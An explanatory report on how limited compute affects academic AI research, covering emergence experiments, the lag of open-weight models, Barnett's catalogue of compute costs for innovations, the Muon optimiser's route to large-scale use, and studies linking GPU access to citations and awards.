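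Pre-training a real language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the team took two of Alibaba's released Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news articles mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was exam questions, the smaller model's runs again split into two groups. In one, accuracy was close to zero because the models hadn't learned to answer in the required format. In the other, it was at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The larger model reached about that level or better every time. The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy.

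The skill that appeared here was mostly the ability to answer in the right format, and a partly reset model isn't the same as one trained from scratch. Even so, this was a controlled experiment on the effect of luck that could run on a few university GPUs.

Berti and colleagues describe another 2025 study, by Sun and Wang, that required no training. Sun and Wang analysed the scores of 1,186 released models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. But pooling so many different models could hide jumps if each model family jumps at a different size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even in small models measured without cut-offs. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.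 A small lab that uses graded scores and repeats its runs will therefore be able to predict some supposedly emergent skills, but it can't count on predicting them all.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, depends even more on released parameters, because a paid service returns text without the underlying calculations. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yang and others traced how a language model completes abstract patterns. The model converts the tokens into abstract symbols, predicts the next symbol in the pattern, and then retrieves the token that symbol stands for.

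Safety researchers also need systems they can attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. They believe the same attack would in principle work on any program trained like AlphaZero, but DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

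### How far behind are the models that outsiders can download?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest score on the index was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2.

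The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

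The real gap is probably larger. Companies have unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and public tests may overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers can train on public questions or similar ones.

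A lag of a few months hardly matters to someone studying how attention works or why training runs vary, but it matters more to someone studying new behaviour in the latest models. For a small lab, a model's size can be a bigger problem than the lag. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need fourteen H100s to hold them at one byte per parameter, so many academics will be working with models that are much more than 177 days behind.

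### What a release leaves out

Most open-weight releases include little besides the parameters. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), lists EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and Hugging Face among the groups that publish data and code. It lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as releasing only weights. Nvidia falls in between, since it releases much but not all of the data for its Nemotron models.

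Even well-funded researchers can be limited by what large labs release. When Du and colleagues checked their findings on Meta's LLaMA models, the largest one did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suspected that Meta had smoothed its published loss curves, but couldn't confirm this because Meta hadn't released copies of the model from that stage.

A model's parameters alone can't show why it turned out as it did. To learn whether one ingredient of pre-training caused a behaviour, researchers need at least two training runs that differ only in that ingredient. Until somebody pays for those runs, researchers can go on believing a wrong explanation, even if thousands of people use the model.

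CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, is the standard example. It was trained to match images with their captions, which researchers call contrastive training. The older alternative is captioning, in which the model predicts an image's caption word by word. In 2021, OpenAI reported that models learned zero-shot classification, sorting images into categories without any examples of them, much faster with contrastive training than with captioning. OpenAI released CLIP, and many people adopted it. *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) describes contrastive methods as the norm from then on, and few researchers kept testing captioning by itself.

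In June 2023, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared captioning and contrastive models fairly in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*. They trained both on the same billion image-caption pairs, with almost the same compute and similar numbers of parameters. They also improved captioning slightly by making the model predict all the words at once for three quarters of the examples, because a model that sees the earlier words of a caption can often guess the later ones without looking at the image.

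They then froze the trained models and tested how useful their image representations were. On ImageNet, a standard photograph-classification test, captioning scored 81.3% and contrastive training 81.4%. On questions about text in pictures, captioning scored 62.2% and contrastive training 56.5%. Captioning still trailed on zero-shot classification, though the gap shrank as the models grew. OpenAI's measurement had therefore been right, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that captioning was worse in general.

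Khandelwal and colleagues blame the delay, which they put at three years, for a premature end to the search for other training objectives. The gap between the two papers was less than two and a half years, but their point holds. They argue that universities are the natural place for such controlled comparisons. Based on the published TPU-hours, and assuming a TPU of that generation matches an A100, four A100s could train the smaller pair of models at full length in about twelve weeks and the larger pair in about ten months. A university could have managed the smaller comparison, although tuning the settings and assembling a billion image-caption pairs would have added a lot of work.

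Companies also influence what outsiders study by deciding what to release. Schaeffer and colleagues worked on GPT-3 because they could query it. They couldn't run the same test on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were also claimed to have emergent abilities, because Google and DeepMind kept those models private. Companies can also end access, as OpenAI did when it shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. Downloaded models remain usable, so anyone who has a copy of a Qwen model can still repeat the Harvard experiment.

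## Do ideas developed on small budgets reach the largest models?

Small labs have been able to study models like Qwen and KataGo. Ideas developed on a few GPUs can also reach companies that train on thousands. One way to see how often this happens is to list the methods used in a large model that its makers described in detail, then look up how much compute each took to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2024.

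Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. A researcher under such a cap would be in much the same position as a university researcher.

### The price of 36 innovations

Barnett's catalogue has 36 pre-training methods used in the two models or in the earlier versions behind them. It leaves out methods that were widely cited but not used. For each method, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations, and added up the results. Some authors supplied figures that their papers lacked. Barnett also recorded the peak speed of the hardware, where the paper gave it. Google's Transformer paper, for example, describes one machine with eight P100s, and its training runs add up to about 4 × 10¹⁹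 FLOP.

The table shows six of the 36. Its last column assumes the utilisation of the original Pythia-1B run.

| Innovation | Where | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Edinburgh | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 5 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 1 day |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Edinburgh | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 3.5 days |
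| ZeRO (2019) | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 | Not enough GPUs |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Stanford | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 16 days |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not given | 27 years |

Byte-pair encoding splits rare words into common fragments, so a model can handle any word with a limited vocabulary. RMSNorm is a simpler normalisation step. FlashAttention calculates attention in blocks that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, which reduces slow transfers to and from main memory. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at once.

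Testing ZeRO takes almost no computation but a lot of hardware. ZeRO is a form of sharding, in which each GPU stores one slice of the model and fetches the others when it needs them. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so the finished model would be the same and there is no need to train one to the end. A few training steps are enough to check whether the model fits in memory and how fast it runs, but testing whether hundreds of GPUs can exchange slices quickly enough requires a large cluster. Five minutes on Microsoft's hardware comes to at most 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the experiments for AdamW, the standard optimiser, which was developed at a German university.

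Nine of the 36 methods, a quarter, took negligible FLOP in this sense. Five of those nine used hardware equal to at least sixteen H100s, and one used nearly 500. (Barnett counts an H100 at about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, a faster version than the one Khandelwal and colleagues priced.)

Barnett found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, which took roughly as much as Pythia-1B. About half also ran on no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps at these levels wouldn't dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

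### How many could a small lab have developed?

A small lab has to stay within both limits, and ZeRO stays within one but far exceeds the other. By our count, 14 of the 36 entries on Barnett's list (39%) stay within both, if we include one with no hardware figure and another that used almost exactly the equivalent of eight H100s. Eight H100s is already at the top of what academics have.

Barnett's hardware result is also less certain than the compute result. Thirteen entries have no hardware figure, and twelve of those took more compute than GPT-2. If all twelve ran on more than eight H100s, as most probably did, the share that fits on eight is about 40%.

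Barnett classifies nine of the 14 low-compute ideas, including the Transformer, as industry work. The other five are byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention and warp specialization, a way of dividing work within a GPU that a Stanford group developed for simulating combustion. These five are among the seven academic ideas in the full list of 36. The labels are rough. LLM.int8(), a method for running models with less precise numbers, counts as industry, although its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who worked with people at Meta and Hugging Face. Still, the researchers behind the low-compute ideas often had access to much more compute.

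The two most recent academic entries weren't small projects. In 2023, Berkeley researchers developed a method for splitting long texts across GPUs and tested it on the equivalent of 400 H100s, about as many GPUs as Harvard's Kempner Institute can reserve for a single project. A large collaboration's 2024 study of training data used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

Barnett counts only published experiments, so the totals leave out false starts. LinMix, a data-mixing study, reports that the whole project used 1.5 times the compute of its published experiments. That factor would hardly matter for RMSNorm. Abandoned ideas matter more, because if one idea in ten works, a group needs ten projects' worth of compute for each success. On four A100s, that is about five weeks for projects the size of RMSNorm and five months for projects the size of FlashAttention.

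The catalogue also leaves out the cost of showing that an idea still works in a large model, which someone else often pays. Testing at that scale can affect whether an idea is adopted. In 2019, multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model generates text, showed little benefit because people tested it mainly on small models, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Llama 3 uses a later version of it.

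Compute requirements are rising too. Among methods that used more than negligible compute, FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14. Hardware speed per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments is roughly doubling annually. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take four A100s almost seventy years.

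All eight entries from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or more than four years on four A100s. But six of the eight came from the company that used them. A company can put its own method into its next model within months, but it has to notice an outsider's idea first, so a catalogue that ends in 2024 will miss many ideas from 2023 and 2024 that took little compute. Compute may also have risen partly because researchers had more of it, rather than because they needed more. Barnett similarly argues that people with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

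OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish a list of the outside ideas in their closed models, so nobody can say whether they use fewer than Meta did or just as many. Barnett also left out post-training, where experiments have usually been cheaper.

### Muon: from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Muon, an optimiser from late 2024, is too recent for the catalogue, but its whole route from a small budget to a very large model is public. It came out of a contest organised by Keller Jordan, whose recipe for training CIFAR-10 networks in about three seconds appeared earlier. Entrants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can, using one machine with eight H100s. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes, which costs $12 at $2 per GPU-hour. By late 2025 the record was under two and a half minutes, or about 60 cents. *How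 the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen of the changes behind the later records, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds.

The contest also addresses Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that authors compare new methods with badly tuned old ones. Here each new method competes with the current record, which other people have already tried hard to improve. Jordan chose not to write a conventional paper on Muon, arguing that good-looking results in an optimiser paper are no guide to whether the optimiser works.

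AdamW treats every parameter separately. It tracks how large each one's recent corrections have been and rescales them, so that all parameters move by similar amounts. Muon works on a whole layer. A layer's parameters form a matrix, and so do the corrections to them, which Muon averages over recent steps into a matrix *M*. Any matrix can be written as

*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Usually a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so a plain update changes the layer along those few and hardly touches the others. Muon uses *U* *V*ᵀ as the update, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal.

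Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow on a GPU. Muon scales *M* down and then applies a formula five times that needs only matrix multiplication. Its effect on each strength *x* is

*f*(*x*) = 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

After five rounds, a strength of 1 and a strength of 0.01 both come out at about 0.70. The weak direction now counts as much as the strong one, although the result isn't exactly 1.

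Muon made the contest's record 1.35 times faster. *Muon optimizer*, the notes published with the code, reports that a model matching the largest GPT-2 cost $175 in compute to train. Nobody had yet shown that Muon would help a company train its models. Many optimisers had beaten AdamW in small tests, but AdamW was still the standard choice.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, paid to test Muon at scale. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage shrank as the team trained larger models on more text. Some parameters kept growing until the low-precision numbers used in training could no longer represent the network's values accurately. The team added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on five times the usual amount of text, the original Muon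 learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either the original or AdamW.

They also found that the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. If an *A* × *B* matrix has all its strengths equal to 1, the squares of its entries add up to the smaller of *A* and *B*. There are *A* × *B* entries, so the mean square is 1 ÷ max(*A*, *B*) and the typical entry is

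1 ÷ √max(*A*, *B*)

Muon gives wider layers smaller updates, so layers of different shapes learn at different speeds. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(*A*, *B*), where *A* and *B* are the dimensions of the layer's weight matrix. This made the updates about as large as AdamW's, so the team could reuse the learning rate already tuned for AdamW instead of tuning a new one for Muon.

With both changes in place, they used each optimiser to train models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The fitted exponents were 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, so the gain should be nearly the same at any scale. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the gain shrinks by about a quarter for every thousandfold increase in compute, but such a small difference between them could be noise.

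Then Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. For comparison, it also trained the same model with AdamW and tested both after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored higher on ten of eleven tests. The margin was tiny on some, such as 60.4 against 60.2 on the MMLU exam questions, and larger in programming and mathematics. Each model was trained only once, so the number of wins is better evidence than any one margin.

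By the six-FLOP rule, these experiments would have taken a small lab about this long:

| Moonshot's experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Long test of weight decay, three runs | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 5 weeks |
| Five model sizes with two optimisers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 5 weeks |
| AdamW twin, to 1.2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | 13 months |
| Moonlight, to 5.7 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²² | 5 years |

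A patient academic group could have done the work in the top two rows, apart from the tuning of AdamW, which the table leaves out, but it might not have known which problems to look for. Moonshot noticed them while training larger models and then studied them in smaller ones. Similarly, the error in the 2020 scaling law was found only after DeepMind's large runs. In the speed contest, entrants had good reason to leave out weight decay, because the runs were too short for parameters to grow too large and it did more harm than good.

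Moonshot went on to use Muon at a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this partly to luck. Moonshot's model consisted mostly of small matrices, and both its way of dividing the work among GPUs and the software of the time happened to suit Muon. The software has since changed, and other companies can't count on the same conditions. *Dion* (2025) calculated that for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Muon's extra calculation could in theory be as little as 0.5%, but that existing software would repeat much of it on many GPUs. Getting an idea into a large model took new engineering as well as GPUs, and these later optimisers are attempts to make it easier.

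Evidence from outside Moonshot also supports Muon, though the size of the gain varies. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an open comparison by the Marin project, found that models of up to 1.2 billion parameters learned 30% to 40% faster per step with Muon and similar optimisers than with a well-tuned AdamW, a smaller gain than Moonshot's factor of two. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested much larger mixture-of-experts models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW.

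Small labs benefited from Moonshot's work. Moonshot released its code and copies of Moonlight from several stages of training, and PyTorch, the software most researchers train models with, now offers Muon with a choice between Jordan's update sizes and Moonshot's. But the benefit is limited because most academics spend their GPU time on fine-tuning rather than pre-training. When Moonshot fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with each optimiser, Muon did slightly worse on all four tests. The gains went mainly to people who could afford to pre-train, although the idea came from a contest in which training runs cost $12.

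### Can researchers still do important work without a large cluster?

Several researchers debated this publicly in 2026. Yi Ma of the University of Hong Kong, Pasquale Minervini of the University of Edinburgh and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who has worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, argued that important work doesn't need a giant cluster. Mengdi Wang of Princeton said research without compute has become impossible. John Thickstun of Cornell agreed with Papailiopoulos but thought the minimum cost had risen.

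Muon is good evidence for the argument made by Ma, Minervini and Papailiopoulos. It was a new idea in optimization, a very old part of machine learning. Its inventors tested it in runs of under an hour, and it was later used to train a model with a trillion parameters. RMSNorm and FlashAttention are further examples.

Wang's statement is too strong if it means that nobody with eight GPUs can contribute. It is much closer to the truth for people with less than that, or for anyone whose field won't accept a method until it has worked in a large model. The contest machine has eight H100s, which few academics own. Renting the machine costs only about $16 an hour, but most academics in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget. Varun Srivastava, who set several of the later records, had GPU credits from a sponsor.

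Thickstun's version fits Barnett's figures best. The academic entries in the table above rise from five hours on four A100s in 2015 to three and a half days in 2019 and sixteen days in 2022. Part of the rise comes from higher standards of evidence. A new optimiser now has to beat a carefully tuned AdamW, and preferably Muon too, at several model sizes.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes post-training, according to a clarification on Twitter reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).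 Kaplan nevertheless described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan's claim is less encouraging than it sounds for people with good ideas and few GPUs, because 10²⁶ FLOP would take four A100s nearly 7,000 years. The claim also covers only how much the models have improved because of better methods, not where those methods came from or what it cost to find them. Barnett could count how many of Llama 3's methods began in a university, but outsiders can't do the same for Anthropic's.

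Kaplan's two statements are compatible if a company needs its compute mainly to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In a formula that describes progress at a frontier company, doubling the compute alone makes progress 1.37 times as fast, and doubling the labour alone, including work done by AI, makes it 1.46 times as fast. By the same formula, a group with a hundredth of the compute and equally good researchers would progress about an eighth as fast. Applying the formula to a lab with four GPUs is a long extrapolation, though. The formula also doesn't distinguish ideas that work at any scale from ideas that need a thousand GPUs to test.

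## Does more compute bring more citations and prizes?

Few ideas spread as widely as Muon did, so people measuring influence across a whole field usually count citations and prizes. Two teams collected the hardware details from thousands of published papers and compared them with how the papers fared. Both found a link between compute and success, but each team's results support opposite conclusions, depending on which numbers one picks.

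### GPUs in foundation-model papers

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, gathered 34,828 papers accepted by eight machine learning and language conferences from 2022 to 2024. A keyword search found 5,889 papers about foundation models, and the share of accepted papers on this topic rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. They used a language model to extract hardware details from the PDFs and took citation counts from Google Scholar. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

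The median paper used four GPUs, the same number the typical academic had in the 2024 survey. The mean was 46, with a standard deviation of 933. Only about a thousand papers gave a count, so these figures are possible only if the largest count makes up more than a third of the total. That one count, which could be an enormous project or a mistake by the extraction program, adds at least 15 to the mean, so the median is the better guide.

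Academic and industry papers reported similar amounts of hardware. Only pre-training papers, 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than others. About 49% of papers dealt with inference and 36% with post-training. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models, followed by OpenAI's closed GPT models, so the typical foundation-model paper starts from a model that someone else paid to train.

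The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total hardware speed correlated more strongly, and institutions with more of it tended to produce work that was cited more. The evidence on acceptance comes from one conference, ICLR, because the other seven don't publish the papers they reject. About 600 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers had, on average, fewer GPUs and fewer authors than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues write in their introduction that GPU access is associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, which this comparison can't support.

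Their summaries also differ, so people can quote the study on either side of the question. In the paper's abstract, they list citations among the things that correlate with compute, but the corresponding sentence on the project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, lists acceptance rates instead. They write in the discussion that more GPUs don't inherently lead to more impact, and in the conclusion that greater GPU power makes publication at a top conference more likely.

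### Hardware and prizes in language research

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied one field over a longer period, using 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined a paper's capability as the number of GPUs in its largest reported set-up multiplied by the peak speed of one GPU. Eight A100s, for instance, have a capability of about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second.

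The median computing capability rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020, less than a third of one A100, to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and medium-sized setups. Even in 2025, only 12% of the papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more.

The team then estimated how a paper's success changes when capability is ten times as high, comparing papers from the same conference and year, on the same topic, and with similar numbers of authors and organisations. They limited the citation analysis to 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 so that each paper had time to collect citations. The award analysis covers 5,357 papers, of which 111 won a prize. The last column shows how much R², the share of the variation between papers that a formula explains, rises when the formula includes capability.

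| Outcome | Change with ten times the capability (95% interval) | Added R² |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank within the same topic and year | +3.5 percentile points (1.3 to 5.8) | 0.0042 |
| Citation rank by a public database's field categories | +1.3 percentile points (−0.5 to 3.0) | 0.0009 |
| Number of citations | +61% (36% to 91%) | Not defined |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | +3.8 percentage points (1.1 to 6.5) | 0.0043 |
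| Chance of an award | +0.9 percentage points (0.0 to 1.7) | 0.0011 |

Using ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of winning a prize (95% interval 1.2 to 2.4), while using newer chips made no detectable difference.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Chen and colleagues stress that hardware is distributed much more unequally than rewards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware capability accounted for 84% to 90% of the total reported, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Per unit of hardware, those papers earned less than a tenth as many citations as the rest. That should discourage a funder from buying one lab a huge cluster.

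If hardware made no difference, the top fifth of papers by hardware would get a fifth of the citations. They got 27% to 32%, so the average paper in that group got 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations as the average paper outside it. Their advantage in awards varied by year, from none to about double.

Of the high-capability papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. This comparison is more useful than the team's figure that 85.5% of high-capability papers missed that tenth. High-capability papers made up a fifth of the total, so at least half of them would have missed it even if hardware had decided everything.

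The added R² of 0.0042 means that capability accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in citation rank. Capability could still give a real advantage, just as a second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning but explains almost none of the variation in who wins. Other factors also predict citations poorly. In a subset of 2,077 papers, year, conference, topic and team size together explained only 9% of the variation.

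The choice of outcome matters just as much. By the fitted formulas, a lab that goes from one GPU to eight of the same kind would gain about three percentile points in citation rank, but about 54% more citations. The figures differ because a few papers collect a large share of citations. In the data of Hao and colleagues, the median foundation-model paper had 8 citations and the mean was 40. One very popular paper can raise the average a lot, but it takes only one place in a ranking. More hardware therefore seems to go with a better chance of a very highly cited paper, and to make much less difference to an ordinary one.

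### Owning GPUs and using them

Capability measures the size of the machine but not how long it ran, so two labs with eight A100s each count as equal even if one used them for an afternoon and the other for a year. To see whether they could measure actual use instead, Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that named their GPUs. Only 92 gave any details about running time, number of runs or tokens processed, and those details varied too much to combine.

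Even the GPU counts are unreliable. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues had both the published count and the author's own answer. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases, the same number in 39%, and fewer in 15%. Some authors explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the final version. Such errors usually make a relationship look weaker, so the link between citations and compute actually used may be stronger than either study found.

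Researchers who query a closed model through a paid service use the company's GPUs and may have none of their own to report. Chen and colleagues rightly treat the compute behind such papers as unknown rather than zero, but that means leaving the papers out.

### Papers that drop out

Most papers are missing because they didn't describe their hardware. In the foundation-model collection, 16.5% of papers gave the number of GPUs, 24% named the type and 13% gave a running time. Among the 312 surveyed papers, human readers found a GPU count in 172 and the extraction program found one in only 116, so the true share of papers giving a count in the whole collection may be nearer a quarter. Reporting rates tend to be higher at conferences that require authors to report their compute.

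The NLP papers were better at reporting their hardware, and the share that gave both the type and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Chen and colleagues found that a paper's mix of companies, universities and countries barely helped to predict whether it reported its hardware. This makes it less likely that the results mainly reflect which institutions report these details, but it doesn't show whether the papers that left them out used more or less compute than the others. The sample also leaves out most work on Google's own chips, since it includes at most a dozen of the 167 papers that mentioned TPUs.

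Selection by reviewers causes a different problem, because almost all the papers in both studies had passed peer review. If reviewers favour large experiments, a paper with small ones has to be better in some other way to be accepted. Accepted papers with small experiments would then be unusually good, and comparing citations among accepted papers would understate the benefit of compute. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on papers from Findings, which publishes work that the same conferences judge sound but leave out of the main programme. These papers have also passed review, so the same bias could affect them. Ten times the capability was associated with a gain of 4.6 percentile points in Findings and 3.5 in the main programme, a difference that could be chance.

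### Rich institutions and popular topics

Papers with at least one industry author reported 85% more capability than comparable papers without one. Companies and rich universities also have well-known researchers, engineers who can help with code, and press offices. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the visibility of its institutions, the gain in citation rank fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points. The remaining gain could still be partly due to talent and good supervision, which no database records.

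Some of the adjustments may remove a real benefit of compute. The main measure ranks each paper against others on the same topic, so it leaves out any extra citations a lab gets by using its GPUs to enter a fashionable topic that poorer researchers avoid or leave. Papers on AI agents and on models that write code reported the most capability, and papers on grammar and sentiment analysis some of the least.

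Citations also depend on visibility. Researchers who build on a released model or dataset normally cite the paper that introduced it, so the paper behind a widely used tool can collect thousands of citations even if it contains no new idea. This doesn't seem to explain much of the gain in rank among the NLP papers. Allowing for whether a paper came with public code or data lowered the gain only from 2.7 to 2.65 points. But neither study includes the companies' own reports on their largest models.

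A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science*, searched more than five million publications across 27 fields and found 25,160 that used AI and acknowledged a supercomputing centre. In biochemistry and related fields, 5% of these were among the most-cited 1%, five times the rate expected by chance. The researchers also estimated that 16% of such papers introduced a term that later researchers took up, against 5% of papers using neither AI nor supercomputing. But supercomputing centres often choose whom to admit by reviewing proposals, so these papers may have done better because reviewers picked stronger projects.

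### Grants of computer time

XSEDE, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, allowed a better test because of how it rationed scientists' time on supercomputers around the country. Every quarter, a committee of about 60 scientists judged how much computing each proposal needed, without knowing how much was available. There was never enough, so the programme cut the recommended amounts by a formula based on how busy the machines were that quarter, the size of the recommendation and how much of the project's money came from the foundation. Projects with the same needs and funding could therefore get different shares of what they needed, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

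Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, used this to study 711 projects started between 2015 and 2022. Holding the recommended amount, funding source, field and starting year constant, they found that projects published about 15% more papers when the share they received was ten percentage points higher. Researchers with more computer time also moved to newer and less popular topics, and their papers covered a wider range of ideas. But those papers got fewer citations. Journal quality didn't change, so Boudou and McKeon suspect the papers were cited less because their subjects had small audiences, not because they were worse.

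If that is right, citation studies can miss the main benefit of extra compute, which is the freedom to work on something unfashionable. The evidence comes from outside machine learning, though, and the most common fields were materials research and biophysics. The average project received 90% of the compute it needed, so the study compares scientists who were slightly short of compute with others who had even less. That is little help in judging the gap between four GPUs and four thousand. The study also leaves out projects that produced no papers, some of which might have succeeded with more computer time. And the increase in papers is suspiciously large, given that going from 90% to 100% of what a project needs takes only 11% more compute.

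Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities. Similar universities got similar machines years apart. New York University had a UNIVAC I, which cost $1.5 million, in November 1952, and the University of Chicago got the same model as a gift in May 1958. Aldighieri and Malpassi compared fields that had relied heavily on hand calculation before 1945 with fields that hadn't, at universities that had a computer and at universities that didn't have one yet.

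Within ten years of a computer's arrival, the calculation-heavy physical sciences had gained about 15% in publications and 22% in citations per paper relative to the other physical sciences. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. Researchers in many of these fields already knew what they wanted to calculate. Lewis Fry Richardson had described how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but nobody could do it usefully until they had a digital computer in 1950.

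A first computer raised citations, while more time on an existing one lowered them. The most likely reason is that the first computer let scientists solve a backlog of important problems, whereas extra supercomputer time went to additional, more unusual projects. In machine learning, a lab that gets its first eight GPUs is probably closer to Chicago in 1958, and a lab that adds two more to its eight is closer to an XSEDE project. Nobody has yet run a comparable study on machine learning.

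### Studies that never began

Counts of published papers leave out studies that researchers gave up before starting, but surveys give some idea of how often that happens. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 about the previous two years. A majority had rejected at least one project for lack of compute (about 43% never had), and three quarters had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason.

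Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. 52% said they would hire someone first if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would buy compute first. The heaviest users of compute worried most about running short of it. But the survey took place months before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer researchers worked on foundation models, so the answers may be different now.

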